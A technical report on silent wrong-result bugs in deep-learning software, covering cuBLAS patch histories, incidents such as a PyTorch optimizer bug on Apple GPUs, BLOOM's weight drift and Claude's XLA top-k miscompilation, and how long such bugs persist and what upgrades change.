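### Fourteen wrong-result bugs in cuBLAS

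cuBLAS is a better subject for a study of closed code, because NVIDIA publishes notes on its individual faults. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes*, the company has issued cuBLAS patches separately from the rest of the toolkit since March 9, 2026, to fix critical bugs. The NVIDIA page on these patches covers 14 of them. It mentions incorrect results or output in 38 entries, but many are repeats, since one fix can go into as many as five patches for different versions of CUDA. Only 14 of the 38 are distinct.

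Most of the 14 occurred in the operation

D = α × (A × B) + β × C

where A, B and C are matrices, and α and β are ordinary numbers. Some depended on "split-K", in which several thread blocks each compute part of every sum in A × B and then combine the parts. Others depended on Tensor Memory, a special memory for matrix arithmetic on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

We can work out how long each bug shipped from the release dates of the version that introduced it and the first version without it. NVIDIA's *nsight compute history* gives September 30, 2024 for CUDA 12.6 Update 2 and January 23, 2025 for CUDA 12.8. The software distributor Anaconda lists March 9, 2026 as the upload date for the cuBLAS version from CUDA 13.2. The notes for 13.2 Update 1 are dated April 12, and NVIDIA's *Index of /compute/cublas/redist/libcublas/linux-x86_64*, a download directory, gives April 28 for patch 13.4.1.

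Later patches have no published date, so some of the figures for how long a bug shipped are only minimums. NVIDIA (2026) announced a preview of CUDA 13.4 on July 17, so a bug fixed only in the second patch for 13.4 Update 1 must have shipped until at least that day.

| Condition for a wrong result | GPUs | Introduced in CUDA | Time shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-K with an inner dimension that does not divide evenly | Hopper, Blackwell | 12.6 Update 2 | At least 575 days |
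| Very long rows or columns in memory | Hopper, Blackwell | 12.6 Update 2 | About 525 days |
| Other work on the GPU, β not 0 | Blackwell, Rubin | 12.8 | At least 540 days |
| Other work on the GPU, β not 0 | Hopper | 12.8 | About 444 days |
| Another kernel using Tensor Memory | Blackwell | 12.8 | About 410 days |
| Emulated 64-bit arithmetic with split-K, or with C and D laid out differently | Ampere and newer | 13.0 Update 2 | At least 225 days |
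| Emulated 64-bit arithmetic beside an outside kernel using Tensor Memory | B200, GB200 | 13.0 Update 2 | At least 225 days |
| Scale factor for NVFP4 output | Blackwell | 13.2 Update 1 | About 16 days |
| Several multiplications in one call, with many thread blocks | Hopper | 13.2 Update 1 | At least 16 days |
| Matrix times vector, with a dimension above 3,145,680 and β not 0 | Desktop Blackwell | 13.3 Update 1 | No dates |
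| Several multiplications in one call | Blackwell, Rubin | 13.4 | At most 141 days |
| Emulated 64-bit complex arithmetic on nearly parallel vectors | Ampere and newer | 13.4 | At most 141 days |
| NVFP4 inputs with one particular kernel setting | B300, Rubin | Not stated | Unknown |
| Triangular complex matrices, with only one row in the result | Ada, desktop Blackwell | Not stated | Unknown |

Every entry lists particular GPUs, and most of the bugs also require an unusual shape, format or setting. The limit of 3,145,680 is 48 × 65,535, and 65,535 is the largest number of thread blocks that CUDA allows along a grid's y or z dimension. The kernel probably gave each block 48 rows and ran out of blocks. The bug involving nearly parallel vectors depended on the input values. A test with random matrices would almost never trigger it, because long random vectors are rarely close to parallel.

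A sum of 1,026 products split among four groups of thread blocks illustrates the split-K bug. If a kernel rounded each group's share down to 256, it would omit the last two products, and the result would be slightly wrong. NVIDIA does not say whether this happened, but the bug occurred only when the division left a remainder and the rounded-down share exactly filled the kernel's internal steps.

Four of the bugs, those in emulated 64-bit arithmetic and in triangular complex matrices, matter mainly for scientific computing. The other ten involve operations that neural networks use. Seven of those ten affected only algorithm 66, one of the numbered algorithms in cuBLAS. That algorithm's code may be unusually error-prone, or cuBLAS may use it very often on recent GPUs. Only NVIDIA has the usage data needed to determine which explanation is right.

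### A multiplication that could fail on a busy GPU

The Blackwell bug that shipped for at least 540 days is a good example of how narrow the conditions can be. NVIDIA introduced it with CUDA 12.8 and fixed it in patch 13.8.2. A matrix multiplication could return incorrect results if all of the following were true:

- The GPU was a Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra or Rubin model.
- β was not zero.
- cuBLAS used algorithm 66 with clusters of at least eight thread blocks, which work together on a group of tiles.
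- The GPU was running other work at the same time.

If an entry of A × B is 6 and the matching entry of C is 10, then with α = 1 and β = 0 the result is 6, and the kernel does not have to read C. With β = 1, the kernel must read C, and the result is 16. A training program can use β = 1 to add each batch's gradient to a running total. NVIDIA does not say how large the errors were or how they arose. Their dependence on other work suggests a timing fault, in which one thread block uses data before another has finished with it.

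In NVIDIA's tests, the configurations that cuBLAS chose automatically failed only in the four-bit format NVFP4. However, a programmer who set the algorithm manually could create a faulty configuration in any format.

An ordinary test of cuBLAS would miss this bug, because developers usually test one operation at a time on an otherwise idle GPU, where the multiplication is correct. A test with β = 0 would pass even on a busy GPU. The bug could also mislead engineers who replay a suspicious step on a second machine to separate software bugs from hardware faults. If the second machine were otherwise idle, the error would disappear and the first GPU would appear defective, so a useful replay has to reproduce the load as well as the data.

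The minimum of 540 days runs from January 23, 2025 to July 17, 2026. The maximum is 681 days, because NVIDIA had published the fix by December 5, 2026. NVIDIA also patched CUDA 12.9, 13.0, 13.2 and 13.3, but it lists no patch with this fix for 12.8, where the bug began, or for 13.1.

A similar bug on the older Hopper GPUs probably mattered more in practice. It also required concurrent work and a nonzero β, but cuBLAS could select the faulty configurations automatically in several common formats, including bfloat16. Some failures ended in a launch error, which would at least have alerted the user.

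### What the shipping times have in common

Five of the 12 bugs with a known origin stayed in released versions for more than a year. Three of them occurred only when the GPU was also running other work, and a fourth only with an uneven split. The fifth required rows or columns larger than 2³¹ − 1 bytes, or more than a billion entries in a 16-bit format. By contrast, NVIDIA took about 16 days to release a patch for the bug that could cause the scale factor for NVFP4 output to be ignored. The most unusual condition that bug required was the NVFP4 format, which NVIDIA was promoting for its newest GPUs, so many users could run into it quickly.

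The times are shorter partly because the records end in December. A bug introduced with CUDA 13.4 in July 2026 can be on the list only if somebody found it within five months. Bugs from the same release that take longer to find will appear later, so the shorter times do not show that NVIDIA has become faster at finding bugs.

Shipping times are longer than latent periods because they also include the time between discovery and repair. NVIDIA listed one of the bugs in 64-bit emulation as a known issue for CUDA 13.2, released in March, but a version of CUDA with the same bug was still available in July.

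### Other NVIDIA libraries

An older CUDA bug, in the 24-bit integer multiplication function __mul24(), has lasted much longer. NVIDIA reports that the function can silently corrupt data when its inputs are constants in the source code, because the compiler incorrectly optimizes a multiplication that overflows. CUDA 11.1 introduced the bug in September 2020, and CUDA 13.2 Update 1 still had it in April 2026. Few deep learning programs are likely to use this function directly.

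A bug in cuFFT, NVIDIA's Fourier transform library, affected some 16-bit transforms of size 1. This is the simplest case, because the transform of a single number is the number itself. NVIDIA knew about the bug when it documented CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, and fixed it in 13.1 four months later.

cuSPARSE, NVIDIA's library for matrices that are mostly zeros, gave incorrect results when multiplying a matrix by a vector in mixed precision. NVIDIA fixed this bug, but two releases later it fixed an accuracy problem in the corresponding matrix-matrix multiplication under the same tracking number, so the first fix evidently had not covered both operations.

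NVIDIA's compiler can also introduce errors into a correctly written kernel. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.1 Update 2*, version 13.0 of the compiler could silently corrupt data in some matrix multiplications on one type of Blackwell chip.

### What outsiders cannot learn from release notes

The 14 entries do not cover even all the bugs that NVIDIA has found. Its regular toolkit notes for CUDA 13.0 to 13.2 list six more wrong-result bugs in cuBLAS that are not listed among the patches. One bug caused grouped matrix multiplications to skip any multiplication whose inner dimension was zero. The product is then zero, but the result should still include β × C.

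A bug's description can also omit that it produces wrong results. In the patch notes, NVIDIA describes an integer overflow in emulated complex arithmetic without mentioning its effect. In the known issues for 13.1 Update 1, it states that the overflow can produce incorrect results when a matrix has more than 2³¹ entries. A square matrix reaches that size at 46,341 rows. With this bug and the six from the toolkit notes, the total is 21.

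Some fixes appear in the release notes only after a delay. According to NVIDIA, the Hopper bug with concurrent work affected cuBLAS versions up to the one in CUDA 13.2, so 13.2 Update 1 was the first release without it. But the notes for that update list only one cuBLAS fix, for a different bug. NVIDIA described the Hopper bug later, when it patched older versions. It may have removed the bug by accident while rewriting the kernel, or it may have realized only afterwards that the bug affected results. Users who read the notes for 13.2 Update 1 when deciding whether to upgrade had no warning of the bug. Outsiders cannot tell how many other bugs NVIDIA has fixed without listing them.

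The notes also include no estimate of how many users a bug affected. That number depends on how often cuBLAS selected the faulty kernel, how often the other conditions held at the same time, and how large the errors were. Many people who use cuBLAS through PyTorch have never seen an algorithm number, and checking an old training run would require records of every kernel selection and of what else the GPU was doing.

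## Incidents in which a silent bug affected a real model

NVIDIA's release notes describe faulty kernels but do not name any affected models. For a few other silent bugs, we know which model went wrong, how people noticed, and what they tried before finding the cause.

### Frozen weights on a MacBook

The most detailed account is *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch* (Simon, 2025), which describes training a sparse autoencoder, a very small network with two layers. The encoder turns 384 numbers into 1,536 and keeps only the largest, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original 384. The loss stopped falling far too early. Simon had trained the same architecture on similar data many times with better results, so a badly chosen setting seemed the likely cause. Simon spent days changing the learning rate, the layer size and the loss function, but it made no difference.

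Simon then looked at the weights themselves. The decoder's weights changed after each step, but the encoder's stayed the same to the last decimal place. The encoder did have gradients, and plain gradient descent updated its weights, so the problem had to involve the optimizer, Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by roughly

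learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the encoder, m was as large as 196,000, but v was zero everywhere, which should be impossible when the gradients are not zero. With a learning rate of 0.001 and an ε of 0.00000001, the formula gives a change of about 20 billion. The weights should have exploded, yet they did not move.

Simon next suspected numerical precision, and training worked after Simon switched from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers. A chatbot suggested that an intermediate value was overflowing, but Simon couldn't find one in the code. PyTorch does not support 64-bit numbers on Apple GPUs, so Simon had also moved the training to the CPU, where it worked with 32-bit numbers too.

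To find out why the GPU code failed only for the encoder, Simon compared the properties of the two weight tensors. The encoder's numbers were in an unusual order in memory because the program had created its initial weights by swapping the rows and columns of the decoder's. PyTorch does this by changing how it reads the memory, without rearranging the numbers. When Simon copied the encoder's weights into the normal order, they began to update.

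PyTorch's code for Apple GPUs made a temporary copy of any tensor with an unusual layout. This is harmless for an input, but an operation that writes to the copy must then transfer the result back to the original tensor. Two operations in Adam, the one that updates v and the one that updates the weights, didn't do this, so PyTorch discarded the new values the GPU had computed. If the update to v alone had failed, the weights would have changed enormously, which would have exposed the bug at once.

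Simon was using PyTorch 2.2.1, and an engineer at Apple had already fixed both operations in version 2.4. But while testing a repair, Simon found the same mistake in the operations that fill a tensor with random numbers. These operations still failed in PyTorch 2.10 on versions of macOS before 15. The known harm was limited to some lost days and a research project on hold.

### Ten days of drifting weights in BLOOM

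BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, was trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. The copies of its LayerNorm weights on different GPUs drifted apart because DeepSpeed clipped their gradients on only one GPU. According to Jiang and colleagues, who studied the case afterward, this went undetected for ten days because the loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers found the drift by luck while investigating another error. Otherwise they would have found it only at the end of training, or after changing how they divided the model among GPUs.

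Jiang and colleagues are inconsistent about how long the repair took. They write in one place that the developers needed 12 days to diagnose and resolve the problem, and in another that merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine days in addition to the ten. The episode lasted between 12 and 22 days, depending on what the 12 days include.

Ten days on 384 GPUs is about 92,000 GPU-hours. Not all of that was wasted, because the developers could merge the copies instead of starting again. The bug's effect on the finished model is unknown. Jiang and colleagues measured the increases in test loss on a small model using eight GPUs, and measuring the effect on BLOOM would require training it again without the bug.

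### Claude and the missing token

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had become worse. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults. A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration of servers with Google's TPUs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault was a miscompilation by XLA.

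The miscompilation affected the step that chooses the next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the program discards the unlikely tokens and draws one of the rest at random. Sorting all the probabilities is slow because Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a faster XLA operation that finds the k most likely tokens but may get the least likely of those k wrong. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation dropped the most likely token.

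In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their model sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which it should always pick that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to mixed precision. The model computed its probabilities in bfloat16, but the XLA compiler may, by default, carry out some operations in 32 bits, so the most likely token could differ from one operation to another.

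As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.4004. One operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits, and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. The most probable token is then dropped, because 0.4004 is less than 0.4010.

In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in approximate top-k, which then began to affect users.

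Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when a routine change to load balancing made the routing error much more common, but the company did not immediately connect the two. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The top-k fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed with the neighbouring operations or when engineers turned on debugging tools.

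In *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report it updated during the investigation, Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. The company rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4, about ten days after the problem began, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says it lasted almost two weeks. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12. Anthropic also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the fault there. It then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of speed.

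The postmortem gives no figure for how many answers the compiler bug affected. It reports that the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour and about 30% of Claude Code users at least once. Roune, who led software development for Google's TPUv3, lists bad medical advice and bad suicide prevention guidance among the possible consequences of the XLA bug, but does not cite a case of either.

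Roune considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any machine learning compiler and suggests that this operation was too new to have been tested enough. The software developer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, observed that Anthropic's published test for the bug only printed the outputs without checking them. He also objected that Anthropic planned to rely on better evaluations instead of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. Theorem Labs argues that tests generated from a description of what top-k should do would have caught the bug. This is plausible, but Theorem Labs made its demonstration after Anthropic had identified the faulty operation, and anyone testing in advance would have had to cover many operations.

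### Training with and without a compiler

Li and colleagues write that the open language model OLMo failed to converge during training because of a torch.compile bug. However, the bug report they cite is titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0". In-loop evaluations are tests run at intervals during training. Their scores could have changed because the compiler damaged the training, or because it miscalculated the scores of a correctly trained model. The case is good evidence that a torch.compile bug affected work on OLMo, but weaker evidence that it ruined a training run.

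Engineers at IBM and Meta also found that training with torch.compile gave different results from training without it. PyTorch's *maximizing training throughput* links one of the discrepancies to PyTorch's attention function and reports a few days of intense debugging. To confirm that the results now matched, the engineers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens four times, once without the compiler and three times with it, using different memory-saving settings. Few projects have the resources for such a test. Some of the original discrepancies may not have been bugs, because compiled code can also round numbers differently.

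When a model behaves differently with and without torch.compile, the version without it can be the wrong one. In the forum thread *Model only converges when wrapped in `torch.compile`*, a user had also applied torch.jit.script, an older PyTorch compiler, to part of a model. The older compiler produced wrong gradients, so the model learned only when the user added torch.compile, which apparently skipped the older compiler. Once the user removed torch.jit.script, the model worked with or without torch.compile.

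### What made the bugs visible

| Incident | Faulty layer | First visible sign | Would an ordinary accuracy test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's autoencoder | PyTorch operations for Apple GPUs | Loss stopped falling early | Only with an earlier result for comparison |
| BLOOM | DeepSpeed's optimizer | Mismatched weights, found by chance | Not during training |
| Claude | XLA's approximate top-k | Complaints from users | No; Anthropic's evaluations missed it |
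| OLMo | torch.compile | Evaluation scores changed | Apparently yes |
| Forum user's model | torch.jit.script | Model learned only when compiled | Yes, but it would not have pointed to the compiler |

Simon could tell that the score was bad by comparing it with earlier runs of the same architecture. Someone training the model for the first time might have accepted the score as the best it could do, particularly because the decoder was still learning.

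Rare errors are hard to see in an average score. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bug affects 1% of answers and spoils half of those that would have been right. A model that normally scores 80% on a benchmark would then score 79.6%. With 1,000 questions, the score's random error is about 1.3 points, so the drop would be too small to detect. The same problem arises with any bug that affects only some batch sizes. The Thai and Chinese characters were much easier to check for, and Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

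Narrower checks would have worked better. Counting how many weights changed after one training step would have exposed Simon's bug immediately, and comparing the LayerNorm copies would have exposed BLOOM's. For Claude, engineers could have compared approximate top-k with exact top-k across the batch sizes in use. None of these checks requires a full training run, but someone has to think of the particular fault in advance.

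A bug can be hard to trace even when its symptom is obvious. Jiang and colleagues describe a torch.compile bug that stopped an entire model from updating if the program ran one iteration without computing gradients. The compiler did not check for that change before reusing compiled code. It is easier to notice that a whole model has stopped updating than that part of it has, but a developer who had not recorded the loss at every step could not tell when the learning stopped.

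People usually narrowed the search by replacing one part of the system at a time. Simon did this with the optimizer, the device and the memory layout, but was misled for a while because switching to 64-bit numbers also changed the device. In *Debugging story*, a programmer whose compiled model generated garbage turned off the later stages of torch.compile and got correct text, so the error had to be in TorchInductor. The programmer then ran a tool that automatically shrinks a failing program, but the tool broke, leaving thousands of operations that could contain the fault.

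### Why these cases do not give a rate

Each of these accounts shows that a particular mechanism can affect a real model. We cannot estimate from them how often that happens, because nobody has counted the training runs and services in which nothing went wrong or a bug went unnoticed.

The sample is also selective. Jiang and colleagues limited their set of 88 silent training errors to cases that had a clear cause and looked reproducible. Seventy came from GitHub issues, 16 from discussion forums and only two from industrial reports, although large companies run many of the most expensive training jobs. Companies may have good reasons not to publish their failures, and those that do publish can describe only what their engineers noticed and managed to explain. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that it does not typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, but made an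 exception because of the scope and complexity of the problems (quoted in Willison, 2025).

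## How long silent bugs last and what version upgrades change

Incident accounts usually begin when somebody notices a problem, but release histories can also cover the time before that, because old versions of a tool usually remain available. Once developers can trigger a bug, they can run the same test on older versions to find where it began. They test a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, discard the half of the range that cannot contain the faulty change, and repeat. Ten tests are enough to find one change among about 1,000. The search can go wrong if something else hides the bug in some versions, as Anthropic's workaround did for the approximate top-k bug.

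The time that a bug affects a user has three parts: the latent period before anybody discovers it, the open duration of the report, and the delay before the user installs the fix. Here is an invented example:

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2024 | A release introduces a wrong-result bug, and a user installs it | |
| September 1, 2024 | Somebody discovers the bug and reports it | 184 |
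| October 1, 2024 | Developers merge a fix and close the report | 30 |
| November 15, 2024 | The next release includes the fix | 45 |
| March 1, 2025 | The user installs that release | 106 |

The user has the bug for 365 days. A study measuring how long bug reports stay open would record 30 days. Counting from the first faulty release to the first correct one, as for the cuBLAS bugs, would give 259 days. Users of a hosted service such as Claude don't install anything, so once the company replaces the faulty version, there is no further delay while they upgrade.

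No published study appears to measure how long silent bugs last in deep learning frameworks. Tambon and colleagues recorded each user's TensorFlow version and the versions in which the bug no longer appeared. But the bug may have been introduced before the user's version, so these records can give only a minimum duration.

### How long reports stay open

How long an issue stays open is much easier to measure, because every issue tracker stores the opening and closing dates. In their study of multi-language frameworks, Li and colleagues report this time for 12 types of bug in MXNet, PyTorch and TensorFlow. The table shows six of them, and its last column gives the average across the three frameworks, weighted by the number of bugs in each.

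| Type of bug | MXNet (days) | PyTorch (days) | TensorFlow (days) | All three (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm design, including losses and gradients | 23 | 75 | 130 | 79 |
| Deployment, including saving and exporting models | 78 | 82 | 67 | 79 |
| Data, including tensor arithmetic and indexing | 55 | 40 | 68 | 51 |
| Processors, including work on several GPUs | 21 | 30 | 99 | 35 |
| Build | 40 | 31 | 34 | 33 |
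| Version compatibility | 58 | 17 | 38 | 28 |

Algorithm design bugs, which include wrong loss values and wrong gradients, stayed open more than twice as long as build failures. This is consistent with silent bugs taking longer to fix, but doesn't show that they do, because every bug type mixes silent bugs with crashes, and in MXNet build failures stayed open longer than algorithm design bugs.

Some of the difference may come from the code. In PyTorch, bugs whose fixes involved more than one programming language stayed open significantly longer than other bugs. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in MXNet or TensorFlow, but those samples were much smaller.

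Yu and colleagues report that about 6% of the 308 bugs they studied in the distributed libraries DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI stayed open for more than a month and drew more than ten comments. The total share open for more than a month could be higher, because this figure excludes bugs with ten or fewer comments.

Yu and colleagues describe a few difficult repairs but do not break down the durations by symptom. A DeepSpeed bug that gave different predictions for the same input and seed took about two weeks and 1,155 lines of changes to fix. A Colossal-AI crash that involved several components took five developers about three and a half months. Adding in-place operations to Colossal-AI's own tensor type took nearly five months. The DeepSpeed bug, the only silent one of the three, was the quickest to fix, but three cases chosen for their difficulty can't establish whether silent bugs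 are usually fixed faster.

### Latent periods in ordinary compilers

The closest comparison for how long bugs go unnoticed comes from conventional compilers such as GCC and LLVM, which turn languages like C into machine code. When something in GCC stops working, its developers often record which code change caused it. In 1,248 such cases up to about 2015, the median time from the change to the bug report was 20 days, the mean was 163 days, and the longest was 3,492 days, or about nine and a half years. These cases include crashes, which people tend to notice quickly.

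Fuzzers, which generate test programs automatically, have found even older faults. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) presents a fuzzer that found seven bugs affecting GCC versions before 12 and eight affecting LLVM versions before 18. One GCC miscompilation came from code dating back to at least 2006, so it lasted almost two decades in one of the most heavily tested compilers. *Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (2016) reports 136 GCC bugs, including crashes, and 43% of them also affected versions at least a year old.

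*Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) focuses on silent errors in the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. A fuzzer called SolSmith found 25 miscompilations and 164 crashes, and the researchers traced 22 of the miscompilations to the changes that introduced them. They measured the days from each of those changes to the fix, which includes both the time the bug went unnoticed and the time taken to repair it. They concluded that routine testing misses miscompilations at first and is unlikely to catch them later, so the bugs stay hidden until a fuzzer or an affected user finds them.

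Seventeen of the 25 bugs never reached users, because the developers fixed them before the next release. The other eight received a public security alert and a severity rating. The two that lasted longest were rated medium and low, and the paper reports no correlation between severity and lifetime, but a moderate correlation would be easy to miss with only eight bugs.

Bugs in ordinary applications seem to last much less time. *Mining Bug Repositories for Multi-Fault Programs* (2024) reports an average of around one to two weeks in a set of Java and Python projects, although most projects had at least one bug that lasted over 100 days. The paper calls these lower estimates because its method may miss a bug in some of the versions that contain it.

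### Why average lifetimes can be misleading

A study of how long reports stay open can miss the slowest ones if it leaves out those that are still open. Yu and colleagues included only closed issues. Suppose a tracker has five reports, of which three closed after 10, 20 and 40 days and two are still open after 30 and 60 days. The median for the closed reports is 20 days, but both open reports have already lasted longer than that.

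Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts unfinished cases for as long as anybody observed them. The standard Kaplan–Meier method works out the share still open after each closure:

day 10: 4/5 = 0.8

day 20: 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6

day 40: 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3

The calculation for day 40 includes only two reports, because one of the open reports had been observed for just 30 days. The estimated share of reports still open first falls below half on day 40, so the estimated median time to closure is 40 days, twice the median for closed reports alone.

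This method cannot correct latent periods, because researchers can't include a bug that nobody has found. Suppose that developers introduce 40 silent bugs at a steady rate over 2,000 days, and that 20 of them take 100 days to discover and 20 take 1,000 days. By the end, people will have found about 19 of the quick ones but only 10 of the slow ones, those from the first half of the period. The average latent period of the bugs found is

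(19 × 100 + 10 × 1,000) / 29 = 410 days

The true average is 550 days. A researcher can correct for the missing bugs by dividing each count by the chance that such a bug would have been found in time. That chance was 95% for a quick bug and 50% for a slow one, so the corrected counts are 19 / 0.95 = 20 quick bugs and 10 / 0.5 = 20 slow bugs.

The correction assumes that developers introduce bugs at a steady rate, and it cannot account for bugs that take longer to find than the records cover. If the project were only 500 days old, every known bug would have been found within 500 days. PyTorch first included torch.compile in a stable release in March 2023, so nobody can yet have observed a four-year latent period there.

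Fuzzing a single version has the opposite bias. In the same example, developers introduce one quick bug and one slow bug every 100 days. On a typical day, the current version therefore contains one undiscovered quick bug and ten slow ones, so a fuzzer is much more likely to find a slow one. The old bugs in GCC and LLVM are good evidence that some bugs stay latent for a very long time, but they do not show how common such bugs are.

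### Changes that come with an upgrade

Users often have to install a whole new version to get a fix, and the other changes in that version can also affect their results. Developers may have deliberately changed a default value or redefined an operation, or they may have accidentally broken something that used to work (a regression). Even a correct fix can cause trouble for people who relied on the old numbers. When Keras corrected how it averaged batch losses, the reported loss in the three-example case rose from 9.5 to 9.67, although the model was the same. A script that rejected any model with a loss above 9.6 would have started rejecting this one.

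The best figures on deliberate changes come from outside deep learning. In *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries*, Montandon, Silva and colleagues (2024) searched the documentation of three Python libraries for changes to default values. After such a change, a program that relies on the old default still runs without an error but may behave differently.

| Library | Changed defaults | Changes that affected behaviour | Programs exposed to at least one change |
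|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 77 | 58 | 35% |
| Pandas | 11 | 5 | 21% |
| NumPy | 5 | 4 | 0.13% |

The other changes affected things such as appearance or speed. A program counts as exposed if it uses an affected function and leaves the default in place, so its results may not have changed. The count may also miss some exposed programs, because the researchers could find only changes that the libraries' developers had documented.

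In one case, scikit-learn 0.22 changed the default for gamma, a classifier setting that controls how quickly the similarity between two examples falls with distance. The old default was 1 divided by the number of features, and the new one also divides by the variance of the data. Montandon and colleagues ran the same script, which sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with both versions. Its accuracy was 0.05 with version 0.21, no better than guessing, and 0.82 with version 0.22. With so many word features, the old gamma was too small for the classifier to tell the posts apart.

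This upgrade helped, but anyone who repeated an earlier experiment after it could get a completely different result. Many would not know which version the original used. Montandon and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 14% of public notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) declare the libraries they depend on. Version numbers are also a poor guide, since five of the six Pandas versions with such changes were minor releases.

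There appears to be no comparable figure for TensorFlow or PyTorch. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) counts 39 TensorFlow operations that developers removed, renamed or reconfigured in version 1.13.1, 59 in version 1.14 and 2,185 in the test version of 2.0. A program that calls a removed or renamed operation normally stops with an error, but one that calls a reconfigured operation may keep running. The paper does not count these two groups separately, but it describes a silent case in which an operation gave different output from TensorFlow 1.4 onward because its probability distribution had changed.

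Other studies also mix silent changes with visible ones. Ho and colleagues attribute about 25% of their 194 PyTorch bugs to inconsistent changes in the programming interface, and some of these bugs cause crashes. Yu and colleagues found that incompatibilities between distributed libraries and outside packages came mainly from PyTorch updates. In one example, PyTorch 2.0 renamed a class that Colossal-AI needed, so Colossal-AI's developers added a version check to import the class under the right name.

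In *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023), an engineer says that early and later versions of TensorFlow calculate gradients differently and that the same code gives different results. This is weak evidence, because the engineer doesn't identify the operation or say whether the difference was larger than rounding error, and also mentions "PyTorch 11.9", a version that has never existed.

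Users' automated tests catch silent changes in behaviour only when a test covers the affected behaviour, according to the review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026).

### Softmax in cuDNN 8.3.0

A developer described one unintended regression on NVIDIA's forum, in *cudnnSoftmaxForward returns wrong result for small tensors when upgrading to 8.3.0*. The developer's software used cuDNN, and some of its regression tests failed after an upgrade from version 8.2.2 to 8.3.0. The developer traced the failures to softmax, whose formula for scores x₁ to x_c is:

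probability of option i = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(x_c))

If all c scores are equal, softmax must give each a probability of 1/c, or 0.25 when there are four. The developer used this to write a test that needed no reference library. The test filled a tensor with zeros, ran softmax and checked that all the outputs were the same. It would miss a fault that made every output wrong by the same amount, but it was enough to expose this bug.

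The test tried every size from 1 to 127 for each of the tensor's four dimensions, about 260 million combinations in all. The developer found that the fault seemed to occur only when the first dimension, the batch size, was 1, which is the case in about 0.8% of the combinations. At first it had seemed to affect small tensors in general. The bug appeared on two types of GPU, one in a Windows computer and one in a Linux computer.

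NVIDIA replied that it would add a warning to the 8.3.0 release notes. In the warning, it confirmed that softmax across channels (the dimension that holds the scores) could give incorrect results for a batch size of 1 in one common tensor layout. Version 8.3.1 fixed the bug.

A batch size of 1 is unusual in training but common in deployment, such as when a program classifies one photograph at a time. A team could therefore have trained and evaluated a model in batches of 32 on cuDNN 8.3.0 with correct results, then deployed it on the same version with a batch size of 1 and got wrong predictions.

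### Freezing a version or upgrading

A team that keeps the current versions in a working system also keeps their bugs. It can deliberately avoid only the bugs it knows about, for example by never running softmax on a single image with cuDNN 8.3.0. Once the developers stop maintaining a version, even its known bugs may never get a fix.

An upgrade can replace one wrong-result bug with another. On Hopper GPUs, CUDA 13.2 Update 1 was the first release without the cuBLAS bug that occurred only when the GPU had other work, but it introduced a bug in calls that perform several multiplications at once.

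*Are Compilers Getting More or Less Reliable?*, a blog post from the time of GCC 4.8, discusses whether to upgrade ordinary compilers. It responds to Miod Vallat, an OpenBSD developer, who argued that GCC had been more trustworthy in the 1990s and that each upgrade now brought new bugs as well as fixes. The post describes an experiment with 100,000 random programs, each compiled at several optimization levels. Every program printed a checksum of its variables, so a checksum that changed with the optimization level revealed a miscompilation.

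| Compiler | Programs that crashed it | Timeouts | Programs compiled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 2.7.2.3 | 13,866 | 68 | 239 |
| Then-current GCC | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Then-current Clang, based on LLVM | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The newer compilers did far better, although GCC had grown from 331,000 lines of code to 1.3 million. GCC's developers fixed its three miscompilations within days, and testing with another 100,000 programs found no more. However, the comparison is biased towards the newer compilers because developers had already used the same program generator to find and fix bugs in them. Random programs may also miss the bugs that affected Vallat. The experiment supports upgrading across many years of releases, but it doesn't show that any particular upgrade is safe.

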